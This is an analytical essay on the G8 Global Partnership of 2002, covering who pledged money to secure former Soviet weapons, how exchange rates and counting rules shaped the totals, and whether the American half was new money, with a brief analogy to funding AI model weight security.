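# The G8 Global Partnership of 2002: Who Paid, Who Did Not, and What It Suggests for Funding AI Weight Security

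## The 2002 Kananaskis agreement and what it was meant to pay for

The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction is an international programme for securing or destroying nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons and the materials and expertise needed to make them. The Group of Eight (G8), then the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom, launched it on 27 June 2002 at a summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The leaders promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for projects, initially in Russia. The United States intended to give half and expected the other members to provide the rest, a formula that became known as "10 plus 10 over 10".

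Specialists call this work threat reduction. One state pays to secure, destroy or redirect another state's weapons, materials or expertise. This makes the donor somewhat safer, but it also protects every country that gave nothing, so governments are tempted to leave the bill to others. They would face the same temptation if they tried to share the cost of protecting AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The Partnership's first decade shows how states responded to the temptation to let others pay when the danger was nerve gas and plutonium.

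### What the Soviet Union left behind

Russia inherited the world's largest chemical arsenal when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The Global Partnership's *Chemical Weapons* puts the declared stockpile at 40,000 metric tonnes, four fifths of it lethal nerve agents, held in munitions, bombs, tanks and bulk containers. The number of munitions is less certain. *G8 10 Plus 10 Over 10*, a briefing by Kenley Butler from late 2002, cites US Senator Richard Lugar's estimate of 2 million rounds. The Global Partnership now puts the number destroyed at 5.6 million, though the two counts may not cover the same objects.

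Russia also had 192 retired nuclear submarines to dismantle and their nuclear material to handle, as Alan Heyes, a former manager of British projects in the region, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Global Partnership on WMD* (2013). Some were rusting in the Arctic, where the Nordic countries wanted to prevent environmental damage.

Another concern was fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Russia was still running reactors that produced plutonium, and by Lugar's count, 60 percent of its nuclear facilities had received no improved security systems or training. The people who had built the weapons were also a risk, because specialists without wages could sell their knowledge. Many lived in communities where a weapons plant had been the main employer, and by 2002 the economies of those communities were very weak.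 Donors eventually helped retrain roughly 90,000 such people across the former Soviet Union, by Heyes's figure.

The United States had been paying to reduce these dangers since 1992 under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after Lugar and his fellow senator Sam Nunn. A White House fact sheet from the day of the summit, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *G8 Global Partnership Against WMD Proliferation, June 27* (2002), lists what American programmes covered. They dismantled strategic missiles, bombers, silos and submarines, and improved the guarding of warheads and fissile material. They also paid for chemical weapons destruction, security for dangerous pathogens, civilian jobs for weapons scientists, border and export controls, and civil reactor safety. By May 2012, according to Lugar's tally, cited in Hakan Akbulut's *The G8 Global Partnership* (2013),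 the work had deactivated 7,619 nuclear warheads and destroyed 902 intercontinental missiles.

Most of what the G8 would name as priorities in 2002 was therefore already on the American list. The clearest exception was dismantling general-purpose submarines, which did not carry strategic missiles. Lugar counted this among the jobs that still needed money, and Butler notes that the United States had no legal mandate for environmental projects, whereas other countries had considerable experience with them. Kananaskis was above all an attempt to get more countries to fund the kind of work that one country, the United States, had funded for ten years.

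### Why the deal came in June 2002

American officials had pressed their allies to give more since the programme began, with little success. In *Senate Hearing on the G8 Global Partnership*, Bolton (2002), then the US Under Secretary of State responsible for arms control, told senators that the United States had provided over $7 billion in the fiscal years 1992 to 2002, while the other members of the G7 (the G8 without Russia) had contributed less than $1 billion. The European Union ran its own assistance programme for the former Soviet states, mainly on nuclear safety, but the United States still did most of the work and bore most of the cost.

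According to Akbulut, that cost rose from about $400 million a year at the outset to around $1 billion, and there was a growing demand, above all in Congress, that other wealthy countries pay more of it. There was impatience with Russia too. John Wolf, then the US Assistant Secretary of State for Nonproliferation, said in August 2002 that Russia now had some $50 billion in the bank and was in a very different position from 1998, the year of its financial crisis.

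The attacks of 11 September 2001 made this old argument more urgent, because the feared buyer of a stolen shell or a few kilograms of plutonium was now a terrorist group that had shown it would kill on a large scale. The G8 leaders also had personal reasons to accept the argument. According to John Kirton (2025), in *Looking Back at Canada's 2002 G8 Kananaskis Summit*, al Qaeda had planned to fly an aircraft into the building where they met in Genoa in July 2001. Kananaskis was their first summit after the September attacks, and Blair (2002), in *2002 Statement on the G8 Summit in Canada*, presented the new partnership as a direct answer to them. A speaker for the Partnership, looking back in an interview with The Trench, accepted that the weapons were Russia's responsibility but argued that Russia could not have dealt with them in time.

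Relations between Washington and Moscow also allowed the agreement. President Bush had announced the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001 and signed a treaty on strategic warheads with President Putin in May 2002. In Bolton's account, these steps let the two governments turn next to non-proliferation. Bush put the "10 plus 10 over 10" proposal to the G8 early in 2002, and officials negotiated for several months. Canada, as host, did much of the work to secure agreement, although its prime minister, Jean Chrétien, had built the summit around poverty in Africa and was determined to keep that focus.

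Ten years of American requests had produced less than $1 billion from the allies, but nine months after the September 11 attacks they accepted a target of $10 billion. The attacks seem to be the only plausible explanation for the difference. However, the equal split between the United States and its allies came from the older dispute over who was paying.

### What the leaders agreed

The four-page text contains a short statement, six principles and nine guidelines. In it, the G8 leaders wrote that they "will commit to raise up to $20 billion" over the next ten years. This figure is a ceiling, with no minimum, no schedule of yearly payments and no table of national shares. The nearest thing to a rule for dividing the cost is a phrase in the guidelines under which members finance projects "according to their respective means".

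The American half does not appear in the G8 text. It comes from the White House fact sheet in the Acronym Institute's collection, which says the United States "intends" to provide the money. The fact sheet attributes the promise to the United States, the G7 and the European Commission, but not to Russia. Butler, writing a few months later, includes Russia among the countries that were to match the American contribution. Nobody seems to have settled the point at the summit, and it became important once Russia's own spending grew. National pledges followed separately over the next year. By October 2002 Bolton counted pledges for about half of the $10 billion due from the others.

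Another clause lets donors pay by cancelling debt. A creditor forgives part of Russia's Soviet-era debt, and Russia spends its own money on agreed projects instead. A separate clause defines which spending counts towards the total, and whether the promised money was new depends heavily on how one reads that clause.

The six principles are about policy more than money, and the G8 addressed them to all countries. States should:

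- strengthen the treaties against weapons of mass destruction and the bodies that implement them;
- account for dangerous materials and keep them secure in use, storage and transport;
- protect the facilities that hold them;
- police their borders against trafficking;
- control exports and transshipment;
- dispose of surplus fissile material, eliminate chemical weapons and keep stocks of dangerous pathogens small.

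Four of the six principles add a duty to assist states that lack the means to comply, and the $20 billion was meant to fund that assistance.

Donors had fought for the guidelines. Several G8 members had earlier promised money to Russia but failed to spend it because they could not agree with Moscow on the legal conditions, and Bolton told the senators that millions of dollars were still unspent for this reason. The guidelines list the conditions that a project agreement should contain. Donors may audit the spending and must have adequate access to the work sites, some of which had been top secret for decades. Russia exempts the assistance from taxes and duties, since otherwise part of every grant would go to the Russian treasury. It also protects donors and their contractors from liability claims, because a foreign firm helping to build a plant for destroying nerve agent could otherwise face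 ruinous damages after an accident. The remaining guidelines cover environmental safety, milestones and the option of suspending a project that misses them, peaceful use of the equipment, open procurement, immunities for government representatives, and the protection of sensitive information.

According to Butler, President Putin agreed to give the other donors the privileges that American programmes already had. But the G8's guidelines only "form the basis" for specific agreements to be negotiated later, whose legal frameworks should include the listed elements "as necessary". A German or Italian contractor gained no protection from the guidelines until its government had concluded an agreement with Russia.

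As for what the money should buy, the leaders listed four matters "among" their priority concerns:

- destroying chemical weapons;
- taking apart retired nuclear submarines;
- disposing of fissile materials, that is, putting surplus plutonium and uranium beyond use in weapons;
- finding work for scientists who had once built weapons.

The list was open, and members ranked its items differently. Russia wanted chemical weapons and submarines first. The United States held that non-proliferation was paramount and said it would press the others to deal with the most critical dangers. Russia's preferences mostly prevailed. Heyes, writing for the Arms Control Association, recalls that a 2011 evaluation he led found that too much of the effort went to Russian projects of marginal relevance to the most pressing proliferation risks. Scrapping submarines, for example, made the Arctic cleaner, which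 mattered to the neighbours who paid for it, but a reactor hull is not an obvious target for terrorists to steal. A donor could spend its whole pledge on such work without doing anything about the worst stores of fissile material.

### Who would hold the money

Each member would spend its own money on projects it chose, under an agreement between its government and Russia's. Bolton told the Senate that the members did not intend to create a common fund or a multilateral body to carry out projects. The United States would continue existing programmes, but others had to start almost from nothing. Canada had only a nominal assistance programme in 2002. In the Government of Canada's *Global Partnership Program*, the foreign minister, Pierre Pettigrew, describes setting up a bureau to run the new one and completing a legal framework with Russia. Some countries took three to four years to set up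 their programmes.

Small donors got round this by piggy-backing, which meant paying into a project that a larger donor was already running under its own agreement with Russia. The Czech Republic, for example, gave about $150,000 towards equipment for the power supply of a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuchye, a sum that could hardly have justified a separate treaty.

The members did share a forum. The leaders had asked for a yearly review of progress, and a group of senior officials took this on in the autumn of 2002. From 2004 the Global Partnership Working Group took over the regular work. Akbulut writes that senior diplomats met in this group four or five times a year to review progress, coordinate projects and sort out problems. The group has no secretariat with a budget. The country that holds the G8 (now G7) presidency chairs it for a year and organises its meetings. The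 full group now meets only twice a year, according to the Global Partnership's *How We Work*, and four sub-groups of experts meet in between.

The group decides by consensus, so a majority can only persuade a reluctant member to pay more, or to move its money from a submarine yard to a plutonium store. A senior official from a G8 country told Heyes that, strictly speaking, there are no partnership projects, only projects that governments and international organisations run and declare to the other members. Some officials who managed such programmes said that the Partnership had no influence on their own country's work, though they found it useful to hear what others were planning so they could avoid duplicating it. Kelsey Davenport (2026), in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*, describes the current method as matchmaking, with the Partnership pairing donors' money and expertise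 with projects that need them.

This looseness let parliaments keep control of their own budgets and prevented a quarrel over one project from holding up the rest, but it also left the forum weak. In 2025 and 2026 Chatham House, a London research institute, carried out the first independent evaluation of the Partnership as a mechanism. The Partnership's summary of the findings lists informality among its strengths, but also reports uneven engagement by members, limited continuity from one presidency to the next, and a concentration of funding and leadership that puts its resilience at risk. Canada revised the founding texts during its 2025 presidency but kept this loose arrangement. The Global Partnership's *Principles & Guidelines* now contain a seventh principle, on emerging technologies and disinformation, and explicitly state that projects are subject to each member's own priorities.

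Membership grew quickly at first. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland joined as donors in 2003. Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, New Zealand and South Korea followed in 2004, when Ukraine joined as a recipient. Kazakhstan and Mexico joined in 2012, after the G8 had extended the Partnership beyond its first ten years. The UK government's *UK 2013 GP Report* (2013) lists 27 members, including Hungary, the Philippines and, still, Russia. The other G8 members excluded Russia from the group in 2014, and the G7 has led the Partnership since then. It now has 30 member countries and the European Union, and newer members include Chile, Georgia, Jordan, Portugal and Spain.

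## What each government promised

A pledge is a government's public statement of what it will give. Unlike a treaty obligation, it has no legal force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, required Russia to destroy its chemical weapons whether or not anyone helped to pay, but no treaty obliged other countries to help. A pledge also differs from an appropriation, which is a legislature's approval of money for a given purpose and year. A target is a sum that a group hopes to reach together, and no single member need be responsible for it. G8 officials called both pledges and targets "commitments," which made them sound firmer than they were.

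American politicians knew that pledged money might not be appropriated. At the October 2002 hearing, printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Progress Report on 10 + 10 Over 10* (2003), Lugar pointed out that the American pledge of $10 billion would need continued support through three more administrations and several Congresses. Bolton conceded that nobody could really project a budget ten years ahead, or perhaps even five.

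### What "up to $20 billion" bound anyone to

The promise in the leaders' statement, "We will commit to raise up to $20 billion", is loosely worded. "Will commit" puts the commitment in the future, although the chair's summary of the same summit uses "committed". "Raise" is broader than "give", so a member could help by persuading a non-member such as Norway to pay. "Up to" sets no minimum, so on a literal reading any amount would have been enough. "We" meant eight governments, including Russia, which was going to receive most of the money.

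The members evidently regarded $20 billion as a sum to aim for, although the wording made it only an upper limit. When the leaders met again at Evian, France, in June 2003, one of their stated goals was "to reach" the commitment, and the G8 Senior Group's *G8 Global Partnership Annual Report* (2004) discussed it under the heading "funding target." The target was for the group as a whole, and the G8 text did not divide it among the members.

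Each government therefore had to provide the figure for its own share. At the 2002 hearing, Lugar asked for a chart showing how much each country would give over the ten years and what work the money would pay for. Bolton replied that some governments had given him notional amounts that they did not want made public, while others had given no number, or none that was satisfactory for the size of their economies. The first public list to include both the European Union's pledge and all the G8 countries' pledges came at Evian. In the annual report presented there, reprinted in Washington File's *G-8 Partnership Makes Progress in Effort to Prevent Spread of WMD* (2003), officials wrote that the collective commitment had become "firm national commitments of up to" a stated sum for each G7 country. The list gives one figure per donor, with no yearly amounts.

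Even a "firm" commitment is hard to break when it is for "up to" €1 billion, and this made compliance hard to grade. The *Interim Compliance Report* (2006) from the G8 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that grades members on their summit promises, is inconsistent. Its summary table gives Japan and the United States full marks and Russia a failing one, but its country entries give all three the middle mark. This may just be careless editing. Still, no government owed a set sum each year, so the graders had little to measure against except whether a government had recently announced more money.

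### Ceiling or floor

The United States signed a pledge of "up to" $20 billion but did not accept that figure as a limit. Bolton (2004), in *Sea Island and Beyond*, told senators that Washington considered it "a floor and not a ceiling", had made this clear at Kananaskis, and hoped to persuade the other members to agree. So two years after the summit, the other members had still not agreed. The leaders kept the words "up to" when they renewed the pledge at Gleneagles, Scotland, in July 2005.

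Commentators also described the pledge inconsistently. The day after the Kananaskis announcement, the Carnegie Endowment's *It Takes More Than Money* (2002) described a promise of "up to" $20 billion. Three years later, *10 Plus 10 Doesn't Add Up* (Wolfsthal, 2005), by an analyst at Carnegie, described a commitment to spend "at least" that much.

The wording of the pledge plainly makes $20 billion a ceiling. The better arguments for reading it as a floor were about need. Flournoy (2005), in *The G-8 Global Partnership*, her testimony to a US House subcommittee, held that the work in the former Soviet Union alone would cost more than $20 billion. At the same hearing, Wolfsthal (2005), in *Nonproliferation and the Group of Eight (G-8)*, recalled that an advisory panel to the US Department of Energy had recommended $30 billion even before the attacks of September 2001. Both may well have been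 right about the cost, but that is not evidence of what governments promised to pay.

The quarrel mattered in practice in 2004, when the members discussed projects in countries such as Iraq, Libya and Albania. If there would never be more than $20 billion, any money spent in Libya would leave less for Russia. Some members wanted funding for such projects to come on top of the $20 billion, and others wanted the projects kept outside the Partnership altogether. According to the Arms Control Association, Bolton wanted jobs for Libyan and Iraqi weapons scientists funded on top of the $20 billion.

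The United States urged everyone to go beyond $20 billion but declined to make up any shortfall in the other governments' half. When Senator Joseph Biden asked in 2002 whether the administration would raise its contribution, Bolton told the committee, "We didn't say 15 + 5." He did not rule out an increase, but he wanted the others to reach their half first.

### The list of pledges

Flournoy, then an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gave the House subcommittee a fuller list than the one from Evian. It includes the small donors that had joined since and converts every pledge into dollars at the exchange rates of 4 May 2005.

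| Donor | Pledge at Evian, June 2003 | Pledge listed in June 2005 | In US dollars, May 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | up to $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Russia | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Germany | up to €1.5 billion | up to $1.5 billion | up to $1.5 billion |
| Italy | up to €1 billion | €1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| European Union | €1 billion | €1 billion | $1.3 billion |
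| France | up to €750 million | €750 million | $971 million |
| Canada | up to C$1 billion | C$1 billion | $800 million |
| United Kingdom | up to $750 million | $750 million | $750 million |
| Japan | up to $200 million | "a little more than" $200 million | "a little more than" $200 million |
| Norway | – | €100 million | $129 million |
| Sweden | – | €10 million and $20 million | $33 million |
| Netherlands | – | €24.1 million | $31 million |
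| Finland | – | €15 million | $19 million |
| Switzerland | – | CHF 15 million | $13 million |
| Australia | – | A$10 million | $7.8 million |
| New Zealand | – | NZ$1.2 million | $870,000 |
| Czech Republic | – | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Poland | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total without Russia** | | | **about $17.1 billion** |
| **Total with Russia** | | | **about $19.1 billion** |

The nine smaller donors promised about $234 million between them. Norway promised more than half of that, and Poland promised the least. The American pledge, spread evenly over ten years, comes to roughly $114,000 an hour, which is more than Poland promised for the whole decade. Bolton valued the newcomers partly for what they added to the Partnership's "political impact", and Poland and the Czech Republic seem to have had little else to offer.

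### Germany, Italy and the exchange rate

Germany's pledge changes from euros to dollars between the two columns. It was €1.5 billion in a written answer that Mike O'Brien, a British minister, gave the UK Parliament in January 2003, and again at Evian. In June 2004 the G8 Senior Group listed it as $1.5 billion, without comment. The G8 Research Group dates the change to that month's summit at Sea Island in the United States.

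In 2002, €1.5 billion and $1.5 billion were almost the same amount. Using that October's exchange rates, Bolton put the European Commission's contribution (€1 billion in the Evian list) at $1 billion and Germany's at $1.5 billion. By May 2005 a euro was worth about $1.295, which made €1.5 billion worth $1.94 billion. Listing Germany's pledge as $1.5 billion therefore took about $440 million off the total. In euros, the pledge was now worth about €1.16 billion, more than a fifth less than before. It is unclear whether Germany reduced its pledge or the earlier lists had the wrong currency, since Bolton's 2002 figure fits either explanation.

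The discrepancy over Italy's pledge is smaller and easier to resolve. O'Brien's answer, which gives each sum "in currency of pledge", lists Italy's as $1 billion. The Evian list, from five months later, gives €1 billion, as do the G8's 2004 report and Flournoy's table. The euro figure is safer because it comes from G8 officials, who repeated it. At May 2005 exchange rates, the two figures differ by about $295 million.

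Exchange rates also changed the dollar total, even when no government changed its pledge. The seven Evian pledges other than the American and Russian ones came to €4.25 billion, C$1 billion and $950 million. The table below converts these same amounts to dollars at three dates, using the exchange rates implied by the dollar figures that Bolton, the G8 Research Group and Flournoy gave for those dates.

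| Rates of | €1 | C$1 | Seven pledges, Germany's in euros | Seven pledges, Germany's in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | about $1.00 | $0.65 | $5.85 billion | $5.85 billion |
| June 2004 | $1.212 | $0.743 | $6.84 billion | $6.53 billion |
| May 2005 | $1.295 | $0.80 | $7.25 billion | $6.81 billion |

The dollar value of the same promises rises by $1.4 billion, or 24 percent, in two and a half years if Germany's pledge is counted in euros, and by almost $1 billion if it is counted in dollars. Bolton reported about $6.5 billion from these donors in June 2004, and Flournoy's figures a year later add up to $6.8 billion. The total rose even though no G8 member had raised its pledge in the meantime, apart from Japan's "a little more than".

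The extra dollars did not necessarily buy more work either, because a German firm that charged in euros cost the same number of euros as before. Britain and Japan had pledged in dollars, so a weaker dollar made their promises cheaper to keep.

### How far the pledges fell short

No count that officials or analysts published in these years showed the other members pledging their full $10 billion. In October 2002 Bolton could name pledges worth $4.1 billion, and he put the total, including pledges still private, at about half the target. In June 2004 he reported $6.5 billion from the G8 countries and the European Union and another $210 million from the newcomers, which left a gap of $3.3 billion. By Flournoy's figures, the gap was still $2.9 billion a year later. The Partnership would therefore have missed its target even if every government had delivered its pledge in full.

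Counting Russia's $2 billion towards the second $10 billion narrows the gap to $1.3 billion in 2004 and a little over $900 million in 2005. Lugar (2004), in *Sea Island and Beyond*, counted Russia among the countries that had pledged to match the American money, but Bolton, at the same hearing, reported Russia's contribution separately, as additional. Russia eventually spent far more than it had pledged, but nobody could have relied on that at the time.

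A further rise in the euro could have narrowed the gap. On the 2005 list, with all other currencies unchanged, closing it would have taken a euro worth about $1.62 with Russia's money included, or about $2.31 without Russia's money.

At Evian the leaders had said the rest could come from "new donors or additional pledges from Partners". The G8 Research Group, which included Russia in its count, assigned the remaining $1.5 billion to countries outside the G8. These countries had pledged less than a sixth of that. Thirteen had joined by June 2005, but Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and South Korea had not yet named a sum.

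The existing members did not make larger pledges either. According to the Senior Group, several governments said their parliaments would not approve an increase until projects in Russia had advanced and the money already promised was being spent. Some also wanted Russia to pay more. Japanese officials had already told Bolton in 2002 that their parliament would ask why it should vote new money for submarines when the old money was still unspent. Bolton found this persuasive and described Japan's $200 million as an initial figure. Three years later the pledge was "a little more than" $200 million, still the smallest in the G8.

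## Whether the promised money was new

A large pledge can add less than a small one if the donor counts money it was going to spend anyway. Additionality is the part of a contribution that the donor would not have spent without the pledge. Measuring it requires a baseline, an estimate of what the donor would have spent without the pledge. For example, a country that already gives $60 million a year to a cause might promise $1 billion over ten years and pay in full. If it would otherwise have kept giving $60 million a year, $400 million of the $1 billion is new.

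Nobody can observe what a donor would have spent over the ten years without the pledge, so analysts use a substitute for this baseline, such as the donor's past average, its latest budget or the plans it had already made. For the United States, more than a third of the $10 billion counts as new under one reasonable baseline, and none of it does under another.

### What the G8 let members count

The G8 guidelines apply to "new or expanded cooperation projects", meaning projects that members start or enhance "on the basis of this Global Partnership". That phrase could have served as a test of additionality, excluding projects that would have gone ahead anyway. But under the next sentence, "all funds disbursed or released after its announcement" count towards the total, so in practice the test was whether the money was disbursed or released after 27 June 2002.

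This rule let donors count money that was not new. A donor that already spent $50 million a year guarding a site and added $5 million could count all $55 million. A donor could also count money it had promised years earlier, as long as it paid after the summit. Several members, including Japan, had made such promises and not yet paid them.

The existing American programmes qualified even if "all funds" is read to mean only funds for new or expanded projects. On the day of the summit, the White House announced in a fact sheet that its main existing projects in the former Soviet states "will be enhanced under the Global Partnership" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *G-8 Adopts $20 Billion WMD Non-Proliferation Programme*).

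Cancelling Russian debt in exchange for Russian spending on agreed projects raises the same problem. Alan Larson, a US Under Secretary of State, told a House committee in July 2002 that Russia did not financially need further debt relief. If so, Washington could expect repayment, and giving it up would be a real cost. But a swap would fund extra work only if Russia increased its spending on the projects, rather than relabelling money already in its budget. By September 2002 American law allowed the Treasury to restructure up to $300 million of Russian debt for such swaps. Butler reports that Germany had committed new money to avoid them altogether.

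### The American baseline

One possible baseline is the yearly average of the $7 billion that the United States had allocated by 2002. Another is spending shortly before the pledge, which was about $1 billion a year from 2000. Flournoy told Congress that the American pledge maintained this level for ten years. The table shows how much of the $10 billion was new under each of four baselines.

| Baseline | Spending expected anyway, over ten years | New part of the $10 billion |
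|---|---|---|
| $7 billion averaged over ten years ($700 million a year) | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| $7 billion averaged over the eleven fiscal years 1992–2002 ($636 million a year) | $6.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Level of 2000 ($1 billion a year) | $10 billion | nothing |
| Level of 2000, rising with inflation of 2 percent a year | $10.9 billion | $0.9 billion less than nothing |

The averages are poor baselines because they include the programme's early years, when spending was lower. If the United States spent about $1 billion in each of the fiscal years 2000, 2001 and 2002, it spent only $4 billion over the previous eight years, or $500 million a year. An average of $700 million is therefore too high for the early years and too low for the later ones. Assistance to Russia alone also grew. The White House's *United States Government Nonproliferation/Threat Reduction Assistance to Russia*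 (2002) gives $4.9 billion for 1992–2002, about $445 million a year, but more than $870 million for 2002.

Flournoy dates the $1 billion level from 2000, before the September 2001 attacks. The Arms Control Association's *Threat Reduction Funding Increase Requested* notes that Congress added $226 million to the Energy Department's non-proliferation account after the attacks. One could argue that this made 2002 an unusual year, although only part of that account paid for work in Russia. The president had also asked Congress for about $1 billion for fiscal year 2003 before he went to Kananaskis, the largest request ever made for this work. The first year's share of the American pledge was therefore already in his budget request when he made the pledge.

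The last row of the table assumes 2 percent inflation, purely as an illustration. Some allowance for rising prices is necessary, because when a government promises a flat $1 billion a year for ten years, the money pays for slightly less work each year.

All these sums are rough. In 2005 GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, still put the total since 1992 at "more than $7 billion", although two more years of spending at the usual rate should have brought it to about $9 billion. An error in the $7 billion would change the first two rows of the table but not the third, which depends only on spending just before the pledge.

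### Iraq, Libya and the rest of the world

Total American spending on threat reduction rose after 2002. Wier and Bunn (2007), in *Funding for U.S. Efforts to Improve Controls Over Nuclear Weapons, Materials*, count nearly $13.3 billion for fiscal years 1992 to 2007. Subtracting the $7 billion allocated by 2002 leaves about $6.3 billion for the next five years, or $1.26 billion a year. That is about $260 million a year more than in 2000.

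Most of the increase seems to have gone to other parts of the world. The administration's fiscal year 2006 request for Russia and the other former Soviet states was only slightly over $1 billion, much like the year before. The Arms Control Association's *Modest Hike in Threat Reduction Budget* found the marked increases in Energy Department programmes, particularly those working outside the region. Akbulut records that the United States later reported spending about $1.7 billion outside the former Soviet Union between 2002 and 2009, or a little more than $210 million a year, in countries including Iraq, Libya, Kenya, Indonesia and Malaysia. The two counts do not cover exactly the same programmes or years, but the $210 million accounts for most of the $260 million rise. Jenkins, who then coordinated these programmes at the State Department, wrote in *The Future Role of the G-8 Global Partnership*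 (2010) that by June 2010 the United States was allocating $450 million a year to other regions on top of its $1 billion.

This money was new compared with the level of 2000, but it is much harder to credit it to the pledge. The 2002 text allowed other countries to become recipients if they adopted the guidelines, but by 2010 only Ukraine had joined on those terms. G8 leaders agreed to projects worldwide in 2008, a decision that G8 (2010) reaffirmed. Jenkins writes that the Partnership's yearly list of projects first included work outside the former Soviet Union in 2009. Much of the $1.7 billion was therefore paid out before the members had agreed that such projects belonged in the Partnership. The United States also had its own reasons for paying. It invaded Iraq in March 2003, and Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December.

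The United States also did not need the $1.7 billion to keep its $10 billion promise, because spending $1 billion a year in the former Soviet states for ten years already came to that amount.

### Where the other donors started

By 2005 the other six G7 governments had pledged about $5.5 billion, compared with the less than $1 billion they had given in the decade before the Kananaskis summit. Even if they would have spent another $1 billion anyway, the remaining $4.5 billion, more than four fifths of the total, was newly promised. At most, just over a third of the American pledge was new.

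Canada is the simplest case. It started almost from nothing, so nearly all of its C$1 billion was new on any baseline.

Britain had been developing programmes since the late 1990s. In Hansard (2003), the record of proceedings in the British Parliament, O'Brien reported that about £15 million was spent in the financial year 2002–03 and about £33 million was expected in the next. At the exchange rate of the time, £15 million was roughly $25 million. The British pledge of up to $750 million averaged $75 million a year, so about two thirds of it was new. The new share was probably somewhat larger, because most of that financial year came after the summit, so the £15 million may already include some of the increase.

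In the same answer O'Brien announced that Britain was willing "to significantly increase" its help with destroying Russian chemical weapons, to as much as $100 million. The money was to come out of the $750 million, so it was new for chemical weapons but did not raise the British total, and anyone adding up such announcements would have counted the same money twice.

The European Union is harder to assess. Its existing nuclear safety programme, TACIS, also paid for some work on accounting for nuclear material, trafficking and jobs for weapons scientists. The Kananaskis guidelines list nuclear safety among the eligible purposes, so the EU could have counted much of its existing work towards its pledge. Flournoy nevertheless judged that the pledges of the EU, Germany and Italy were mostly additional to what they had planned before the Partnership. Earlier plans are a better baseline than past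 spending because they show what a donor already intended to spend, but Flournoy gives no figures for them.

### Did the American half add anything?

The case that it did not can be set out in four premises:

1. By 2002 the United States was already spending about $1 billion a year on threat reduction in the former Soviet states.
2. Its pledge of $10 billion over ten years came to the same $1 billion a year.
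3. The G8's rule let it count existing programmes towards the pledge.
4. Without the pledge, it would have gone on spending at least as much.

If all four premises are true, the American half added no money. This is close to how the pledge was read at the time. Boese (2002) wrote in *G-8 Leaders Agree to Fund Threat Reduction Programs* that the initiative "simply commits the United States to continue its current level" of spending. Akbulut also concludes that the agreement required little or no increase from Washington. The budget figures and the text of the guidelines support the first three premises. The dispute is over the fourth, which concerns what the United States would have done without the pledge.

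Akbulut replies that the pledge assured another ten years of American money, and in 2002 there were reasons to value this assurance. The Pentagon could not commit its threat reduction funds until the government certified that Russia was eligible or the president waived the requirement. Bolton had warned that Russian help for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes could threaten new initiatives, including the Partnership. Wolf said that neither Russia nor the allies should assume that the United States would keep paying regardless of what they did themselves. Butler worried that the yearly funding might not survive a change of administration or attempts to tie it to Russia's behaviour. After the pledge, a president who wanted to cut the funding would have to break a public promise to six allies.

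The budget record gives this reply only modest support. Wier and Bunn found that Congress added money to the administration's request in every fiscal year after the attacks. The administration had made the pledge, but for fiscal year 2007 it proposed to cut the Pentagon's programme by 10.6 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Plans Changes in Threat Programs*. For 2008 it requested $996 million for controls on nuclear weapons, materials and expertise abroad, 13 percent less than the estimate for the year before. The programmes eventually received $1.317 billion, almost a third more than the request, according to a later count by Newman and Bunn (2009) in *Funding for U.S. Efforts to Improve Controls Over Nuclear Weapons, Materials*.

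It is also unclear who in Washington would have enforced the pledge. The Energy, Defense and State Departments each prepared their own budgets, and separate subcommittees in Congress approved them. Wier and Bunn point out that the government never considered all the threat reduction budgets together, so nobody had the routine task of checking that they added up to $1 billion.

None of this refutes Akbulut. The 2008 request for all threat reduction, including chemical and biological work, was still $1.3 billion, so the pledge may have set a minimum that the proposed cuts never went below. But support in Congress seems enough to explain the steady funding without the pledge.

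Plans made before the summit would be better evidence. American budget documents often project spending several years ahead. If the February 2002 documents already projected about $1 billion a year for the former Soviet states, the pledge added nothing in those years. If they projected a decline, the difference between the projections and later budgets would be a fair estimate of what the pledge protected. Records of officials citing the $10 billion to stop a cut in later budget disputes would also help. Spending after 2012 is a weaker guide, because much of the Russian work was due to finish by then anyway.

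The other part of the reply is that the American promise drew in other donors. Butler describes the Partnership as an attempt to "leverage" money the United States was already committing into a much larger sum. On this view, it matters little that the American half was old money. The other six governments promised at least $4.5 billion more than they would have given at their old rate. If the American offer caused even a fifth of that, it brought in $900 million at no extra cost to the United States.

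But the September 2001 attacks could have produced the same increase, and the allies pledged about $3 billion less than the United States, so they did not act as if the formula bound them. Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, said on the day of the announcement that his country would contribute because the work would benefit the whole world, and he did not mention matching anyone. The negotiating records from the first half of 2002 could settle the question if they show that governments made their pledges conditional on the American half or raised them after Bush proposed the formula.

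Even money that was new by every baseline did not necessarily improve security. Flournoy found in 2005 that American projects had kept up their pace since Kananaskis but had mostly not accelerated. In 2009 Newman and Bunn concluded that secrecy, complacency, bureaucracy and worries about sovereignty held back most programmes against nuclear terrorism more than their budgets did.

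## How money was held up between promise and spending

Pledged money had to go through several steps before it could help destroy chemical weapons. For example, after the president pledged money for the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuchye, Congress had to appropriate it, and American and Russian negotiators had to settle the legal terms for using it in Russia. The Pentagon's main contractor then had to sign up a Russian firm to do the work. At that point the money became contracted funds, meaning that a signed agreement tied it to one project but nobody had yet paid it out. It became spending when the Pentagon paid the bill, but no nerve-gas shells were destroyed until Russia ran the finished plant.

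| Stage | Who controlled it | What could stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The donor's government | Reluctance to name a sum, or a small one |
| Appropriation | The donor's parliament | Budget deficits, doubts about earlier projects, conditions that Russia had not met |
| Legal agreement | Both governments, and often their parliaments | Disputes over liability, tax and access; slow ratification |
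| Contract | The donor's agency, its main contractor and the Russian officials who approved local firms | Too few bidders, high prices, bankruptcy |
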